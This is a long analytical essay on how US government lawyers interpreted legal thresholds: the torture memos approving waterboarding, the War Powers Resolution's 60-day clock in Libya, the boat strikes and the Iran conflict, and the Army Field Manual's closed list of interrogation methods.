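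In 2002 the lawyers had warned that their advice might not hold if the facts changed. CIA lawyers got around that warning in June 2003, at a meeting with Gonzales about the number of applications. They said the classified opinion was a "safe harbor", meaning that interrogators who stayed within its facts were certainly acting lawfully, but those who went beyond them were not necessarily breaking the law. Gonzales reportedly agreed. The logic is sound in that approving 40 seconds does not make 41 a crime, but it turned the facts that had limited the approval into examples of what was allowed.

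A month later the CIA told senior officials, including Vice President Dick Cheney, that it had waterboarded Mohammed 119 times, well short of Helgerson's later count. CIA minutes record Ashcroft as saying that this was "well within" the opinion. Patrick Philbin, a Justice Department lawyer who attended, disputed the minutes. He remembered that he and Ashcroft found the number worrying and that Ashcroft urged caution, although neither man thought it broke the law. By both accounts, Ashcroft still considered the waterboarding legal, even though the total was far above anything the CIA had described in 2002.

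After reading Helgerson's report, Goldsmith advised the CIA to suspend waterboarding. The agency's director had already suspended all the harsh methods three days earlier.

### A better definition with the same result

Daniel Levin, who became acting head of OLC when Goldsmith left, recalled that his first reaction to the general opinion was "this is insane, who wrote this?" He took unusual care over waterboarding and had CIA interrogators do it to him. On August 6, 2004, he told the CIA that it could lawfully waterboard a prisoner named Janat Gul, though he called this "a close and difficult question". He limited the waterboarding to two sessions a day, twenty minutes a day in total, and fifteen days in a thirty-day period, which would have allowed up to five hours in a month. The CIA reportedly never waterboarded Gul.

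Levin had therefore approved waterboarding before he finished the new public definition. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Legal Standards Applicable Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2004), dated December 30, set out that definition. It replaced the general opinion entirely, dropped the sections on presidential power and criminal defenses, and changed every element that the 2002 lawyers had narrowed.

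| Element | August 2002 | December 2004 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe physical pain | As intense as the pain of organ failure | No medical equivalent; need not be "excruciating and agonizing" |
| Severe physical suffering | The same thing as severe pain | A separate category, if the suffering lasts or persists |
| Prolonged mental harm | "Months or even years" | Some lasting duration, with no set minimum |
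| Specific intent | Severe pain must be the "precise objective" | Left undefined, but a good motive is no excuse |

Levin's 2004 memo improved on the 2002 memo. He rejected the health-benefits statutes as a guide to what "severe pain" means, and he tightened the good-faith defense. The 2002 lawyers had said that an honest belief was enough, even if it was unreasonable, whereas Levin's example was someone who had first made a "reasonable investigation".

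Levin did not replace the organ-failure standard with anything more exact. He acknowledged that nobody has an objective way to measure pain, and he relied instead on civil cases in which courts had found torture. Most involved extreme brutality, such as beatings with metal pipes or pulling teeth with pliers. In one case, against the estate of Ferdinand Marcos, the victim's captors had at times put a towel over his nose and mouth and poured water down his nostrils. Levin listed many other abuses in that case, so it doesn't show that water alone would be enough, but he knew that a court had considered something very like waterboarding in a finding of torture.

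Levin's treatment of physical suffering mattered most for waterboarding. The 2002 lawyers had cleared the technique by arguing that suffering meant the same as pain or, alternatively, that waterboarding was too brief to count as suffering. Levin rejected the first argument because it made the words "or suffering" redundant. He made the second part of the general definition, writing that severe physical suffering must have "some extended duration or persistence as well as intensity".

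Levin's main argument for adding duration to the physical half of the definition was that a broad category of physical suffering would include mental distress that Congress had deliberately excluded. That is a good reason to require that the suffering be physical, but it doesn't explain why the suffering must also last. He added that dictionaries describe suffering as a "state" or "condition", which is weak support because a state can be brief. A federal appeals court that he quoted had treated duration as one factor among several, writing that torture is more likely "the more intense, lasting, or heinous the agony". Under that approach, extreme intensity could make up for a short duration.

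In a footnote, Levin wrote that his office had reviewed its earlier opinions on detainees and did not think the new standards would change "any of their conclusions". The opinion approving waterboarding was still classified, so most readers could not know that the footnote applied to it. The footnote was consistent with the new definition only because Levin had kept the requirement that suffering must last.

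### The safeguards of May 2005

Steven Bradbury, who succeeded Levin, finally replaced the classified opinion on May 10, 2005, with two new ones. In the first he considered thirteen methods separately, and in the second he considered them in combination. He found no torture in either case. He accepted Levin's definition and went through it element by element for waterboarding:

- **Physical pain:** CIA medical staff said the technique did not hurt, and the two men who had undergone it repeatedly had apparently felt no pain.
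- **Physical suffering:** Each application would last at most 40 seconds and the distress would stop when the water did, so it "would not be expected to have the duration required".
- **Mental harm:** Bradbury called this the "most substantial question", but neither military trainees nor the CIA's three prisoners had shown prolonged harm.

He wrote that there may be "few more frightening experiences than feeling that one is unable to breathe". The obstacle to calling waterboarding torture was therefore the required duration of the suffering rather than its intensity, and the result depended on what he timed. A single application lasts seconds, but a prisoner who undergoes several in a session, and knows that more may follow the next day, could be in distress for much longer.

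Bradbury relied heavily on safeguards. A third opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of United States Obligations Under Article 16* (2005), lists the main ones. CIA headquarters had to approve the harsh methods for each prisoner. Medical staff examined the prisoner beforehand, monitored him throughout, and could stop the interrogation. The CIA could use the waterboard only if it had credible intelligence of an imminent attack, strong signs that the prisoner had information that could prevent it, and reason to think other methods would not work in time.

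The conditions about an imminent attack might limit how many people the CIA waterboarded, but they don't affect whether waterboarding is torture. Having useful information does not make a prisoner's suffering less severe, and Levin had written that the statute has no exception for a "good reason". The conditions were more relevant to Bradbury's third opinion, which concerned cruel and inhuman treatment short of torture. He could weigh the government's purpose there because the test was whether its conduct "shocks the conscience".

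The medical safeguards do bear on severity, but they left the difficult judgment to the CIA's medical staff. Bradbury reasoned that sleep deprivation, for instance, would not cause severe suffering because the staff would step in if a prisoner showed "extreme physical distress". A doctor working in a secret prison for the agency running the interrogation then had to decide, without a definition, when distress became extreme. Monitoring cannot settle what "severe" means, though it can prevent injuries, and the CIA said that its medical staff had already limited how often and how much in total the waterboard could be used.

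Bradbury acknowledged that the trainees' experience differed from the prisoners', not least because trainees were waterboarded only once or twice. But he did not directly address a warning that the CIA's Office of Technical Service had given OLC in July 2002. The office described the methods as harmless for student volunteers but wrote that "we do not believe we can assure the same here" for a man who thinks he will be treated this way for the rest of his life. The 2002 lawyers had also received that warning before they signed.

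The new definition gave critics inside the department an argument they could not have made before. Because it treated physical suffering as separate from physical pain, Philbin objected to the opinion on combined methods. He did not think Bradbury had shown that keeping a prisoner awake for days, shackled to the ceiling in a diaper, while interrogators used other methods would fall short of severe suffering. Bradbury remembered the dispute differently and said that Philbin had urged him to go back to treating pain and suffering as the same. James Comey, the deputy attorney general, approved the opinion on individual methods, including waterboarding, but tried to stop the one on combinations. He thought it irresponsible to give such advice without a particular prisoner in mind. Gonzales, by then attorney general, let the opinion on combinations go ahead.

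### The ethics inquiry

The Office of Professional Responsibility began investigating the 2002 opinions in 2004 and finished in July 2009. It examined whether the lawyers had met their professional duties to exercise independent judgment and give thorough, objective and candid advice, not whether their conclusions about the CIA's methods were right. Under its rules, a lawyer commits misconduct by intentionally or recklessly violating a known and unambiguous obligation. The investigators needed only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that misconduct was more likely than not, whereas state bar authorities generally require clear and convincing evidence.

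The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility found that Yoo had committed intentional misconduct and that Bybee had acted in reckless disregard of his duties. It did not find misconduct by Philbin, Bradbury or the other officials involved.

The investigators got some of their best evidence from comparing drafts. The first draft, from April 2002, used dictionaries to define severe pain as intense and hard to endure. In May Yoo asked the junior lawyer working with him whether the US Code used "severe" in the same way elsewhere, and the lawyer found the health-benefits statutes. The June draft described severe physical pain as likely to come with serious injury, "such as damage to one's organs or broken bones". By July 12 the draft had dropped broken bones, and its examples were organ failure, impairment of bodily function and death. Yoo said that he had only paraphrased the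 statutes. The investigators didn't believe him, because every change raised the threshold for severe pain.

The sections on presidential power and criminal defenses were added later. On July 13 the CIA asked for a promise that the department would not prosecute its interrogators. Michael Chertoff, the head of the Criminal Division, refused. Two days later Yoo wrote that the opinion should include a footnote saying it did not address presidential power or possible defenses. He met Gonzales at the White House on July 16, and work on both subjects began immediately afterward. When Philbin advised Yoo to remove the new sections, Yoo replied, "They want it in there." Yoo told investigators that he, Bybee and Philbin had thought the opinion was incomplete without them. The investigators thought it more likely that someone at the White House meeting had asked for them, perhaps because of Chertoff's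 refusal.

This evidence is circumstantial, and part of the record is missing because the department could not recover most of Yoo's emails. The investigators argued more broadly that the errors consistently favored the CIA. Ordinary carelessness would probably have produced some mistakes in the other direction, though investigators looking for permissive errors may overlook strict ones. Yoo told them, "I had actually thought that we prohibited waterboarding," and added that press accounts described a very different technique from the one in the opinion.

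### Why Margolis overruled the findings

In January 2010 David Margolis, the senior career official who reviewed the misconduct findings for the department, declined to adopt them and did not allow the investigators to refer Yoo and Bybee to their state bars for discipline.

He said he was not endorsing the opinions. He found that both men had shown poor judgment by overstating the certainty of their conclusions and giving too little attention to counterarguments. But misconduct required violating a known and unambiguous obligation, and he was not persuaded that the investigators had identified one. He called it a close question whether Yoo had intentionally or recklessly given misleading advice, but thought that Yoo sincerely held his extreme views of presidential power.

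The investigators' report partly supports Margolis's main objection. They acknowledged that earlier cases offered "little guidance" on how to apply the duty of candid advice to such a situation. They relied instead on two statements of how OLC should work, both written after the advice at issue, one by former OLC lawyers in December 2004 and the other by Bradbury in May 2005. Both statements describe their principles as long established, and lawyers already know that their advice should be honest, but a lawyer facing discipline can fairly ask which rule was clear at the time.

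The duty to be "thorough" and "candid" also sets no measurable limit. It is reasonable to resolve doubt in favor of the accused in a criminal or disciplinary case, but the lawyers' duties were supposed to restrain how they read the torture statute, and they turned out to be too vague to enforce.

### Bybee's defense of the wording

Bybee has argued that critics misread the organ-failure passage. He says that the opinion never required organ failure and that Congress later adopted similar language.

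He is right that the definition did not require a prisoner to suffer organ failure. The opinion's opening says that pain must be "equivalent in intensity" to the pain of a serious injury, and its later versions of the test also compare levels of pain. But even Yoo could not explain the comparison. When asked to describe the pain of death, he said he assumed it was very painful but did not know.

Some readers also took the passage as a test of injury. The day after Bybee signed, a CIA lawyer cabled the interrogators that the methods should not produce severe pain or suffering and, for example, that no "severe physical injury (such as the loss of a limb or organ)" should result. The cable, sent before the first authorized use of the waterboard, omitted Bybee's distinction between the intensity of pain and the injury itself.

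His point about Congress refers to the Military Commissions Act of 2006, which narrowed the list of war crimes that American courts could punish. One crime on the narrowed list was cruel or inhuman treatment, which covered "serious" physical pain or suffering. Congress defined that as bodily injury involving a substantial risk of death, extreme physical pain, serious burns or disfigurement, or significant loss or impairment of a limb, organ or mental faculty. The resemblance is real, and it even suggests an argument that helps Bybee: if a lesser crime than torture requires an injury this grave, torture should require at least as much.

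In the 2006 law, however, Congress listed extreme pain and organ damage as alternatives, so it did not use one to measure the other. It was defining "serious" pain for a war crime, and it left "severe" undefined in the torture statute. A 2006 law is also weak evidence of what Congress meant when it wrote the torture statute in 1994. According to Bradbury, OLC had a central role in drafting options for the 2006 law, and the CIA sent extensive comments. The similar wording may therefore partly reflect the executive branch's own view of pain, which makes it poor independent support for Bybee.

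### Who interpreted the new wording

Levin and Bradbury may have kept approving waterboarding because it was lawful under the statute. Levin despised the 2002 reasoning and underwent waterboarding himself, and he still thought it was legal. The statute's requirement of prolonged mental harm is narrow, and a careful lawyer who believed the CIA's evidence could conclude that waterboarding was legal. This is the best argument against seeing the later opinions as a further narrowing of the definition of torture.

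Lawyers in the same office made all three assessments and relied largely on facts from the CIA, which wanted approval, so the assessments were not independent. By 2004 the CIA had waterboarded three men, so a finding of torture would have implied that its officers had committed serious federal crimes on the Justice Department's advice. Goldsmith said that even withdrawing the general opinion caused "enormous consternation" because officials feared for the whole program.

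Disagreement could also hurt a lawyer's career. Philbin said that David Addington, the vice president's counsel, told him in 2004 that he would block any promotion for Philbin, and that Cheney later helped keep him from a senior post. Comey believed that Levin lost the chance to lead OLC because he had not "delivered" on interrogation. Comey also worried that Bradbury, who wanted the job permanently, would be open to the same pressure. Bradbury firmly denied that anyone had pressed him for a particular answer and said the only pressure was to finish quickly.

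After interviewing fourteen of the CIA's prisoners, the International Committee of the Red Cross concluded in February 2007 that the treatment they described amounted to torture, to cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, or to both. It applied international law to the prisoners' accounts, so its conclusion doesn't settle what the American statute means. American courts might have settled that, but they never had the chance. Bradbury wrote in his opinion on cruel treatment that he could not confidently predict whether a court would agree with him, but that "the question is unlikely to be subject to judicial inquiry".

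OLC's definition of torture never stopped waterboarding. The CIA last waterboarded a detainee in March 2003, while the organ-failure standard was still in force. According to Bradbury, the agency's director later dropped waterboarding from the program as a matter of policy, after Congress passed new limits on the treatment of detainees and the CIA talked with Senator John McCain. In January 2009 President Obama limited interrogators to a list of approved methods and barred officials from relying on anything the Justice Department had written about interrogation law between September 11, 2001, and his inauguration, including Levin's careful definition as well as Bybee's.

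## "Hostilities" and the 60-day limit on military action

The 2002 opinions interpreted a statutory definition of torture that contains no number, but presidents have also argued their way around a law that has one. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, to prevent another Vietnam. It gives a President who takes the country into "hostilities" without authorization from Congress 60 days to end them. The number is clear, but Congress did not define "hostilities", and presidents of both parties have continued military action past the deadline by arguing that the 60-day count never started or had already stopped.

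### How the 60-day clock works

A President must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending US forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. He must then stop using those forces within 60 days unless Congress declares war, authorizes the action or extends the period, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution*. He can take up to 30 more days if military necessity requires it.

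The 60 days start when the President submits the report or when it was due, so he cannot avoid the deadline by not reporting. But a report that starts the 60 days is due only if hostilities are under way or imminent, and the President is the first to judge whether they are. From 1975 through March 2017, presidents submitted 168 reports under the law, and only one cited the clause that starts the 60 days, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). President Ford sent that report in 1975, after Cambodia seized the American merchant ship *Mayaguez*, and the military operation was already over when he sent it.

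The legislative history supports both a broad and a flexible reading. A House committee said it had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because the new term was "somewhat broader in scope". "Hostilities" would also cover a confrontation in which nobody had fired a shot but there was a "clear and present danger of armed conflict". Senator Jacob Javits, one of the law's main sponsors, accepted that the word was vague and said the decision "would be for the President to make".

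In 1975 Congress asked the executive branch how it interpreted "hostilities". Lawyers for the State and Defense Departments replied that US units had to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". Their definition required shooting by both sides, though the kind of standoff without shots that the House committee described might still count as "imminent" hostilities. Later administrations built on the lawyers' answer.

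### Libya in 2011

In March 2011 President Obama joined an air campaign against the forces of the Libyan dictator Muammar Qaddafi, under a UN Security Council resolution to protect civilians. He reported to Congress within 48 hours. On April 4 the United States handed command to NATO, but American aircraft continued to refuel allied planes, gather intelligence and attack air defenses, and Predator drones struck other targets. Congress had not voted to authorize the operation when the 60 days ended on May 20, and Obama continued it.

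Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the decision before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in *Libya and War Powers* (2011). He argued that the operation was not the kind of "hostilities" Congress had in mind, because its mission, the exposure of US forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. US forces had suffered no casualties, and no US troops were on the ground. By comparison, the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo had involved more than 14,000 strike sorties in 78 days.

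Koh had a reasonable argument about the law's purpose. Congress wanted to stop presidents from sliding into long ground wars that it could not easily end, and Libya looked nothing like Vietnam. Precedent also supported him, because earlier administrations had read "hostilities" to exclude fighting that was more dangerous for American forces than the Libya mission, which had no American casualties. The Reagan administration denied that US marines in Lebanon were in hostilities, although attackers killed four of them and wounded several dozen. It took a similar view in 1987 and 1988, when American forces repeatedly fought Iranian forces in the Persian Gulf. In 1993 the Clinton administration told Congress that "intermittent military engagements" in Somalia did not require withdrawal, and more than two dozen American soldiers died there that year.

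These precedents are weaker evidence than they appear, because most of them are presidents' own claims about their operations. An administration that avoids the deadline creates a precedent for the next one, whether or not it read the law correctly. The precedents also make the four factors hard to apply. Koh cited the absence of casualties as a reason the law did not apply to Libya, but the law had not been treated as applying to the Lebanon operation either, despite the deaths there.

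Koh acknowledged that he might have reached a different conclusion if any of the four factors had been absent or "present in different degrees", but he did not say what degree would have changed the answer. His four factors are therefore open-ended, like the word "hostilities" itself, and two lawyers who agreed on every fact about Libya could still disagree about whether the word applied.

Senior government lawyers disagreed, according to a *New York Times* report that Jack Goldsmith, the former OLC head, discussed in *President Obama Rejected DOJ and DOD Advice, and Sided with Harold Koh* (2011). Caroline Krass, the acting head of OLC, and Jeh Johnson, the Defense Department's general counsel, reportedly told Obama that the operation did amount to hostilities. In their view, he had to end or scale back the mission after May 20. Obama instead sided with Koh and the White House counsel, Robert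 Bauer.

Fox News, citing the same report, said one disputed point was whether firing missiles from drones counted as hostilities. The reporter, Charlie Savage, later told a conference that Krass and Johnson had based their view on whether the United States was still firing missiles, according to Lawfare's *Liveblogging Session 7*. Their test was much closer to an operational criterion than Koh's. Obama could have met their test by grounding the armed drones while keeping the refueling planes in the air, and anyone with the flight records could have checked.

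OLC normally collects other agencies' views and then issues its own opinion, which a President can overrule but rarely does. This time the White House asked Krass for her views informally, alongside those of other lawyers, and Obama chose between them. Goldsmith accepted that the President had the authority to do this, but thought a President who decides a legal question before OLC does will inevitably be influenced by wanting to keep his policy. OLC had supplied the narrow reading its client needed in 2002, but it reportedly refused to do so in 2011, and the White House relied on other lawyers instead.

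Senator Richard Lugar pressed Koh on the House committee's explanation that "hostilities" was broader than "armed conflict". In written answers, *Questions for the Record* (2011), Koh said that US forces were in an armed conflict in Libya under international law, but not in hostilities under the War Powers Resolution. He argued that these were separate legal tests and that the committee had defined neither term. His point about international law is fair, but his reading makes "hostilities", which Congress chose for its breadth, cover less than "armed conflict", which Congress rejected.

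Koh also warned against reading the law so mechanically that it would cut off useful operations. Congress had already provided for such operations by allowing a 30-day extension and reserving the power to authorize them itself. In 1980 OLC had concluded that the 60-day limit was constitutional and that, in practice, it required the President to convince Congress that the forces were still needed. Koh told Lugar that the executive branch still held this view. But if the President can decide that an operation falls short of hostilities, he can continue it past 60 days without convincing Congress.

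### Strikes on suspected drug boats

On September 4, 2025, the Trump administration told Congress that it had struck a boat allegedly carrying drugs in the Caribbean. More strikes followed there and in the Pacific. Shortly before the 60 days ended in early November, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of OLC, told a small group of lawmakers that the law did not prevent the strikes from continuing, according to the Daily Herald.

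A senior official gave the reasoning to the Washington Examiner, in *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements*. The official said that, even on its broadest reading, the law applied to "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". Drones carried out most of the strikes, and the naval vessels that launched the drones were too far away for the boats' crews to endanger anyone on board. Roll Call (2025) reported that the official also cited legal opinions from the Reagan and Clinton administrations.

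Of Koh's four factors, only the exposure of US forces clearly supports the same result here.

| Factor | Libya, as Koh described it | Boat strikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mission | Supporting role in a NATO operation under a UN resolution | An American campaign without a UN mandate |
| Exposure of US forces | No casualties or active exchanges of fire | Crews of the boats could not reach US personnel |
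| Risk of escalation | Little chance of a wider war | Signs by late October that Trump might attack targets in Venezuela |
| Military means | Mostly refueling and intelligence, with some strikes | Lethal strikes, mostly by drones |

Escalation was a real possibility, since the United States went on to attack Venezuela and capture its president, Nicolás Maduro. In January 2026, the Justice Department released an OLC opinion concluding that this operation did "not rise to the level of war in a constitutional sense" (Pompilio, 2026, *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*). The lawyers were interpreting "war" in the Constitution, not "hostilities", but the President again avoided a vote in Congress because his lawyers judged the operation too small to count as war.

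The argument about the boats has some support in the statute's text. Congress wrote of introducing US forces *into* hostilities, and Koh had inferred from this that Congress was mainly concerned with dangers to American troops. A drone strike on a small boat does not draw thousands of soldiers into a foreign war.

Critics reply that presidents have previously reported strikes that posed little risk to US forces. FCNL (2026), a Quaker advocacy group, cites President Clinton's 1998 strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan, Obama's on Houthi sites in Yemen in 2016 and Trump's on Syria in 2017 and 2018. These reports don't necessarily show that presidents considered the strikes hostilities, because the law also requires reports on some other deployments and presidents almost never cite the clause that starts the 60-day clock. FCNL also points to resolutions from 2019 and 2020 in which Congress treated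 the refueling of foreign warplanes over Yemen and the drone killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani as hostilities. Trump vetoed both, so neither became law, but they still undercut the claim that Congress had accepted the executive branch's reading.

If "hostilities" require danger to Americans, a President can avoid the 60-day limit by using weapons that keep Americans out of range. On this reading, the campaign against the boats could go on indefinitely because the people on them could not shoot back. In 1973 Congress could hardly have foreseen a long campaign of killing by remote control. The law's purpose can therefore support either side, depending on whether Congress wanted to protect soldiers or to keep its role in deciding when to use force.

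The administration also says it is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, and it uses that claim to justify killing suspects rather than arresting them. As in Libya, it claims an armed conflict without hostilities. Outsiders cannot properly test the reasoning because the administration has not published OLC's opinion on the strikes. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Court Hears Arguments on Releasing Memo* describes a lawsuit seeking the opinion's release.

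### The ceasefire with Iran

The United States went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and agreed to a ceasefire on April 7. On May 1, the day of the 60-day deadline, Trump wrote to Congress that there had been no exchange of fire since the ceasefire and that the hostilities "have terminated", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump tells Congress on 60th day of Iran conflict* (2026). A full-scale war obviously amounted to hostilities, so instead of arguing, as before, that an operation had never reached that level, he argued that the hostilities had ended in time.

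Hostilities would naturally end with a ceasefire, and the lawyers' 1975 definition, which refers to "exchanges of fire", supports Trump's reading. Even the critics at Just Security (2026) called his theory "hardly unprecedented". But US forces were still blockading Iran by sea. In a letter to Trump published by the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026), senators argued that the blockade counted as hostilities and that both sides had continued to use lethal force. Even if hostilities had ended, the law also covers situations where they are clearly imminent, and an armed standoff during a shaky truce plausibly qualifies.

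On May 7 the United States bombed an Iranian port and the city of Bandar Abbas. An American official said the bombing neither restarted the war nor broke the ceasefire, according to Axios' *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers* (2026). Six days earlier, Trump had cited the lack of shooting as evidence that hostilities were over.

The ceasefire collapsed in July, and Trump notified Congress that military action had restarted (CBS News, *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers*, 2026). Senators from both parties then questioned whether the administration was evading the law by starting a new 60-day count (IANS, *Trump's Iran war authority faces scrutiny*, 2026).

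How many days the administration had left when fighting resumed depends on whether the ceasefire paused the 60-day clock or reset it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had testified that the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire", according to The War Zone's *Iran Ceasefire Means Trump Needs No Congressional Approval To Continue War* (2026). A pause would have left the administration 24 days, the time between April 7 and May 1, while a reset would have given it another 60. If a ceasefire resets the clock, a President could fight for 59 days, stop briefly and begin again, so the law would limit each round of fighting but not the war as a whole. Yet a reset is sometimes right, since nobody would count a new war against the same country ten years later as day 61. Congress never specified how long fighting must stop before the clock resets.

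Trump told reporters he did not think the law was constitutional, and other senior officials had said the same. But as Executive Functions' *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy* observes, he neither refused to comply on those grounds nor used the 30-day extension. By reinterpreting "hostilities", he could keep the forces in place and still say he had obeyed the law.

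### "Imminent" threats

In a white paper that NBC News published in February 2013, Justice Department lawyers considered when the government could kill a US citizen abroad who was a senior al Qaeda leader. They required three things: an informed, high-level official had to find that the leader posed an "imminent" threat of violent attack, capture had to be infeasible, and the operation had to follow the laws of war. But they wrote that a threat could be imminent without clear evidence of a specific attack "in the immediate future". An official could infer the threat if the leader had recently been involved in planning attacks and nothing suggested that he had stopped.

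The lawyers had a serious reason for this. A terrorist group does not mass troops at a border before it attacks, and the government may get only one chance to strike a leader in hiding. If it waits until he sends the bombers, it may be too late. But on this reading a man can be an imminent threat for years, and whether he counts as one depends more on his role than on when he will attack.

The 2002 lawyers' narrow definition of "severe" gave the government more freedom to act by making a prohibition cover less. The white paper's broad definition of "imminent" had the same effect because it made a permission cover more. A drafter who worries only about narrow readings will therefore miss the risk from broad ones.

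### Choosing what starts the count

A shorter limit would not have settled the disputes over Libya or the drug boats, because Koh and Gaiser would still have argued that the count never began. It would have mattered for Iran, because a 30-day limit would have run out around April 1, before the ceasefire, and Trump could not have said that hostilities had ended in time. But a ceasefire before any deadline would have raised the same question of whether the count had stopped. Anyone who puts a number in a law, whether it limits days of fighting or an AI model's computing power, also has to define what gets counted and when the counting starts.

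Congress could have had the 60-day clock start at an event that outsiders can check, such as US forces firing on people or property abroad. That trigger would have covered the drone strikes in Libya, the attacks on boats and the bombing of Bandar Abbas. It would have missed a blockade enforced without shots, so the law would need a separate provision for blockades. Congress would also need a rule for stopping the clock. For instance, the clock could stop only after 180 days without fire, and any attack before then would count toward the original 60 days.

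A trigger this broad would cover some minor operations. That would matter little for a rescue or a single raid, which is usually over long before day 60. It would matter more for a small, useful mission that lasts for months, because Congress might fail to vote on it even if most members approved. Javits and his colleagues avoided an exact definition partly because they feared restricting a future President in circumstances they could not predict.

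Even a clear trigger needs someone other than the President to enforce it. In *Lowry v. Reagan*, a case about the Persian Gulf operations, a federal judge found that Congress had deliberately omitted "fixed legal standards" and had meant the question of hostilities to be settled politically, by the President and Congress. The 60-day deadline did force administrations to explain themselves. Gaiser briefed lawmakers shortly before it, and Trump wrote to Congress on the day. The interrogation lawyers faced no such deadline, and their opinion approving waterboarding stayed secret for years.

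## The Army Field Manual as a closed list of permitted methods

After the interrogation opinions became public, Congress gave interrogators a closed list of permitted methods rather than trying to define "severe". Interrogators may not use a method missing from the list, even if nobody would call it cruel. The list bound only the military at first, and Congress took ten years to extend it to the CIA.

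### From military prisons to the whole government

The Detainee Treatment Act of December 2005 combined an open-ended ban with a list of permitted methods. The ban protects everyone in US custody from "cruel, inhuman, or degrading treatment or punishment". The U.S. Code's *Detainee Treatment* chapter defines that phrase by referring to the Fifth, Eighth and Fourteenth Amendments, which also use broad terms, such as "cruel and unusual". Bradbury had concluded in May 2005 that the CIA's methods met those constitutional standards, so a lawyer who accepted his reasoning would have thought the ban changed little.

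The Army field manual's list of interrogation methods was stricter than the ban on cruelty but protected fewer prisoners. Interrogators could use only techniques "authorized by and listed in" the manual, but this rule applied only to people in the Defense Department's custody or facilities (Congressional Research Service, 2009). The ban on cruelty, by contrast, covered the whole government (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The CIA held its prisoners in its own secret prisons, where the list did not apply.

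In September 2006 the Army replaced its old manual with Field Manual 2-22.3, the Department of the Army's *Human Intelligence Collector Operations* (2006). According to the Federation of American Scientists, it contains 19 interrogation techniques, three of them new. Most are ways of talking to a prisoner, such as offering him incentives or persuading him that resistance is futile. The Army wrote in the preface that interrogators could use only the listed techniques on any detainee, "regardless of status or characterization".

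Congress tried to extend the list to the CIA in an intelligence bill passed in early 2008. JURIST's *Bush vetoes intelligence bill restricting CIA interrogation tactics* (2008) reported that President Bush vetoed the bill in March and that the Senate had passed it with less than the two-thirds majority needed to override him. In his *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval* (2008), Bush argued that terrorists train to resist the techniques in public manuals, so the CIA needed a separate, classified program. This is a real drawback of a published list. The Pentagon had considered the same problem in 2006, when it thought about classifying parts of its new policy but decided to publish everything.

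Bush added that his objection was not about waterboarding, which was no longer part of the CIA's program. He relied on the Attorney General's finding that the program was lawful. That finding would not have mattered under the bill, which would have barred the CIA from using any method the manual did not list, including those its lawyers considered mild.

On January 22, 2009, two days after he took office, President Obama imposed the list on the whole executive branch in Executive Order 13491. He also told the CIA to close its detention facilities. Interrogators could rely on the manual for legal protection, but not on the Justice Department's Bush-era legal interpretations unless the Attorney General issued further guidance. They therefore no longer needed an opinion on the torture statute to know whether a method was allowed.

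But any later President could revoke Obama's order, just as it had revoked one of Bush's. In June 2015, Senator Patrick Leahy called a permanent law "unfinished business" in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2016* (2015). Congress passed one that November as section 1045 of the annual defense act, *Public Law 114–92* (2015). Just Security's *The President's NDAA signing statement re* notes that section 1045 in effect turned two parts of Obama's order into a statute. It covers people held by any US agency in an armed conflict, and a President cannot repeal it alone.

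### Waterboarding under the ban and the list

A lawyer applying the torture statute has to ask whether waterboarding causes severe pain or suffering, while one applying section 1045 has to ask whether the manual authorizes and lists it.

| | Torture statute | Section 1045 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the lawyer must judge | How much the prisoner suffers, how long any harm lasts and what the interrogator intends | Whether the technique is in the manual |
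| Where the evidence comes from | Largely the agency that wants to use the technique | A public document |
| Result for waterboarding | OLC approved it in 2002, 2004 and 2005 | Forbidden |

The CIA's evidence about military trainees has no bearing on whether the Army Field Manual permits waterboarding. The method would still not be on the manual's list even if every trainee had recovered within minutes, or if an interrogator honestly believed he would cause no lasting harm.

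Because the manual lists what interrogators may do, reading a technique narrowly also reduces what they are allowed to do. Someone who wants to approve waterboarding has to stretch the definition of a listed technique to include it, as the Justice Department stretched the meaning of "imminent".

The Army bans waterboarding by name, alongside mock executions, beatings, electric shocks and several other methods. Among the listed techniques, "Fear Up" is probably the best candidate for permitting it, because waterboarding creates fear and "Fear Up" lets an interrogator create a fear or exploit one the prisoner already has. But Section 1045 requires interrogators to use each listed technique "strictly in accord with" the manual's conditions and limitations, so they cannot treat "Fear Up" as permission for something the manual forbids elsewhere.

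A ban on waterboarding by name would be weaker without the closed list. Water torture has had several names over the past century, and an interrogator could change the equipment or the prisoner's position and claim to be using a different technique. The closed list forbids any such variant, along with any other method nobody thought to ban, unless the Army adds it. The ban by name is still useful because it stops a lawyer from arguing that waterboarding falls under a method the Army allows.

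The Army Field Manual also gives interrogators a test for doubtful uses of the listed techniques. An interrogator is told to ask whether he would think a fellow soldier had been abused if the enemy used the technique on that soldier, and whether the technique could violate a law or regulation. If either answer is yes, he must not use it. Two soldiers could disagree about what counts as "abused", but the manual tells an interrogator who is in doubt to seek legal advice before he goes ahead.

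### Publicity, notice and Red Cross visits

A closed list would offer little protection if officials could secretly change it or misreport what happened in interrogations. In section 1045, Congress added several safeguards against both.

The manual must remain public, and the Defense Department must publish any revision 30 days before it takes effect. If officials add a harsh technique, members of Congress and the press can object before anyone uses it. The notice period doesn't give Congress a veto, though, and 30 days is very little time to pass a law.

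Every agency must also notify the International Committee of the Red Cross about anyone it detains in an armed conflict and give it "prompt access" to the prisoner. The Red Cross can then hear the prisoner's account, which may differ from the agency's. The Red Cross issued its report on the CIA's prisoners in 2007, almost four years after the last waterboarding. Earlier visits could have alerted officials, while the program was still running, that the CIA's waterboarding differed from its description.

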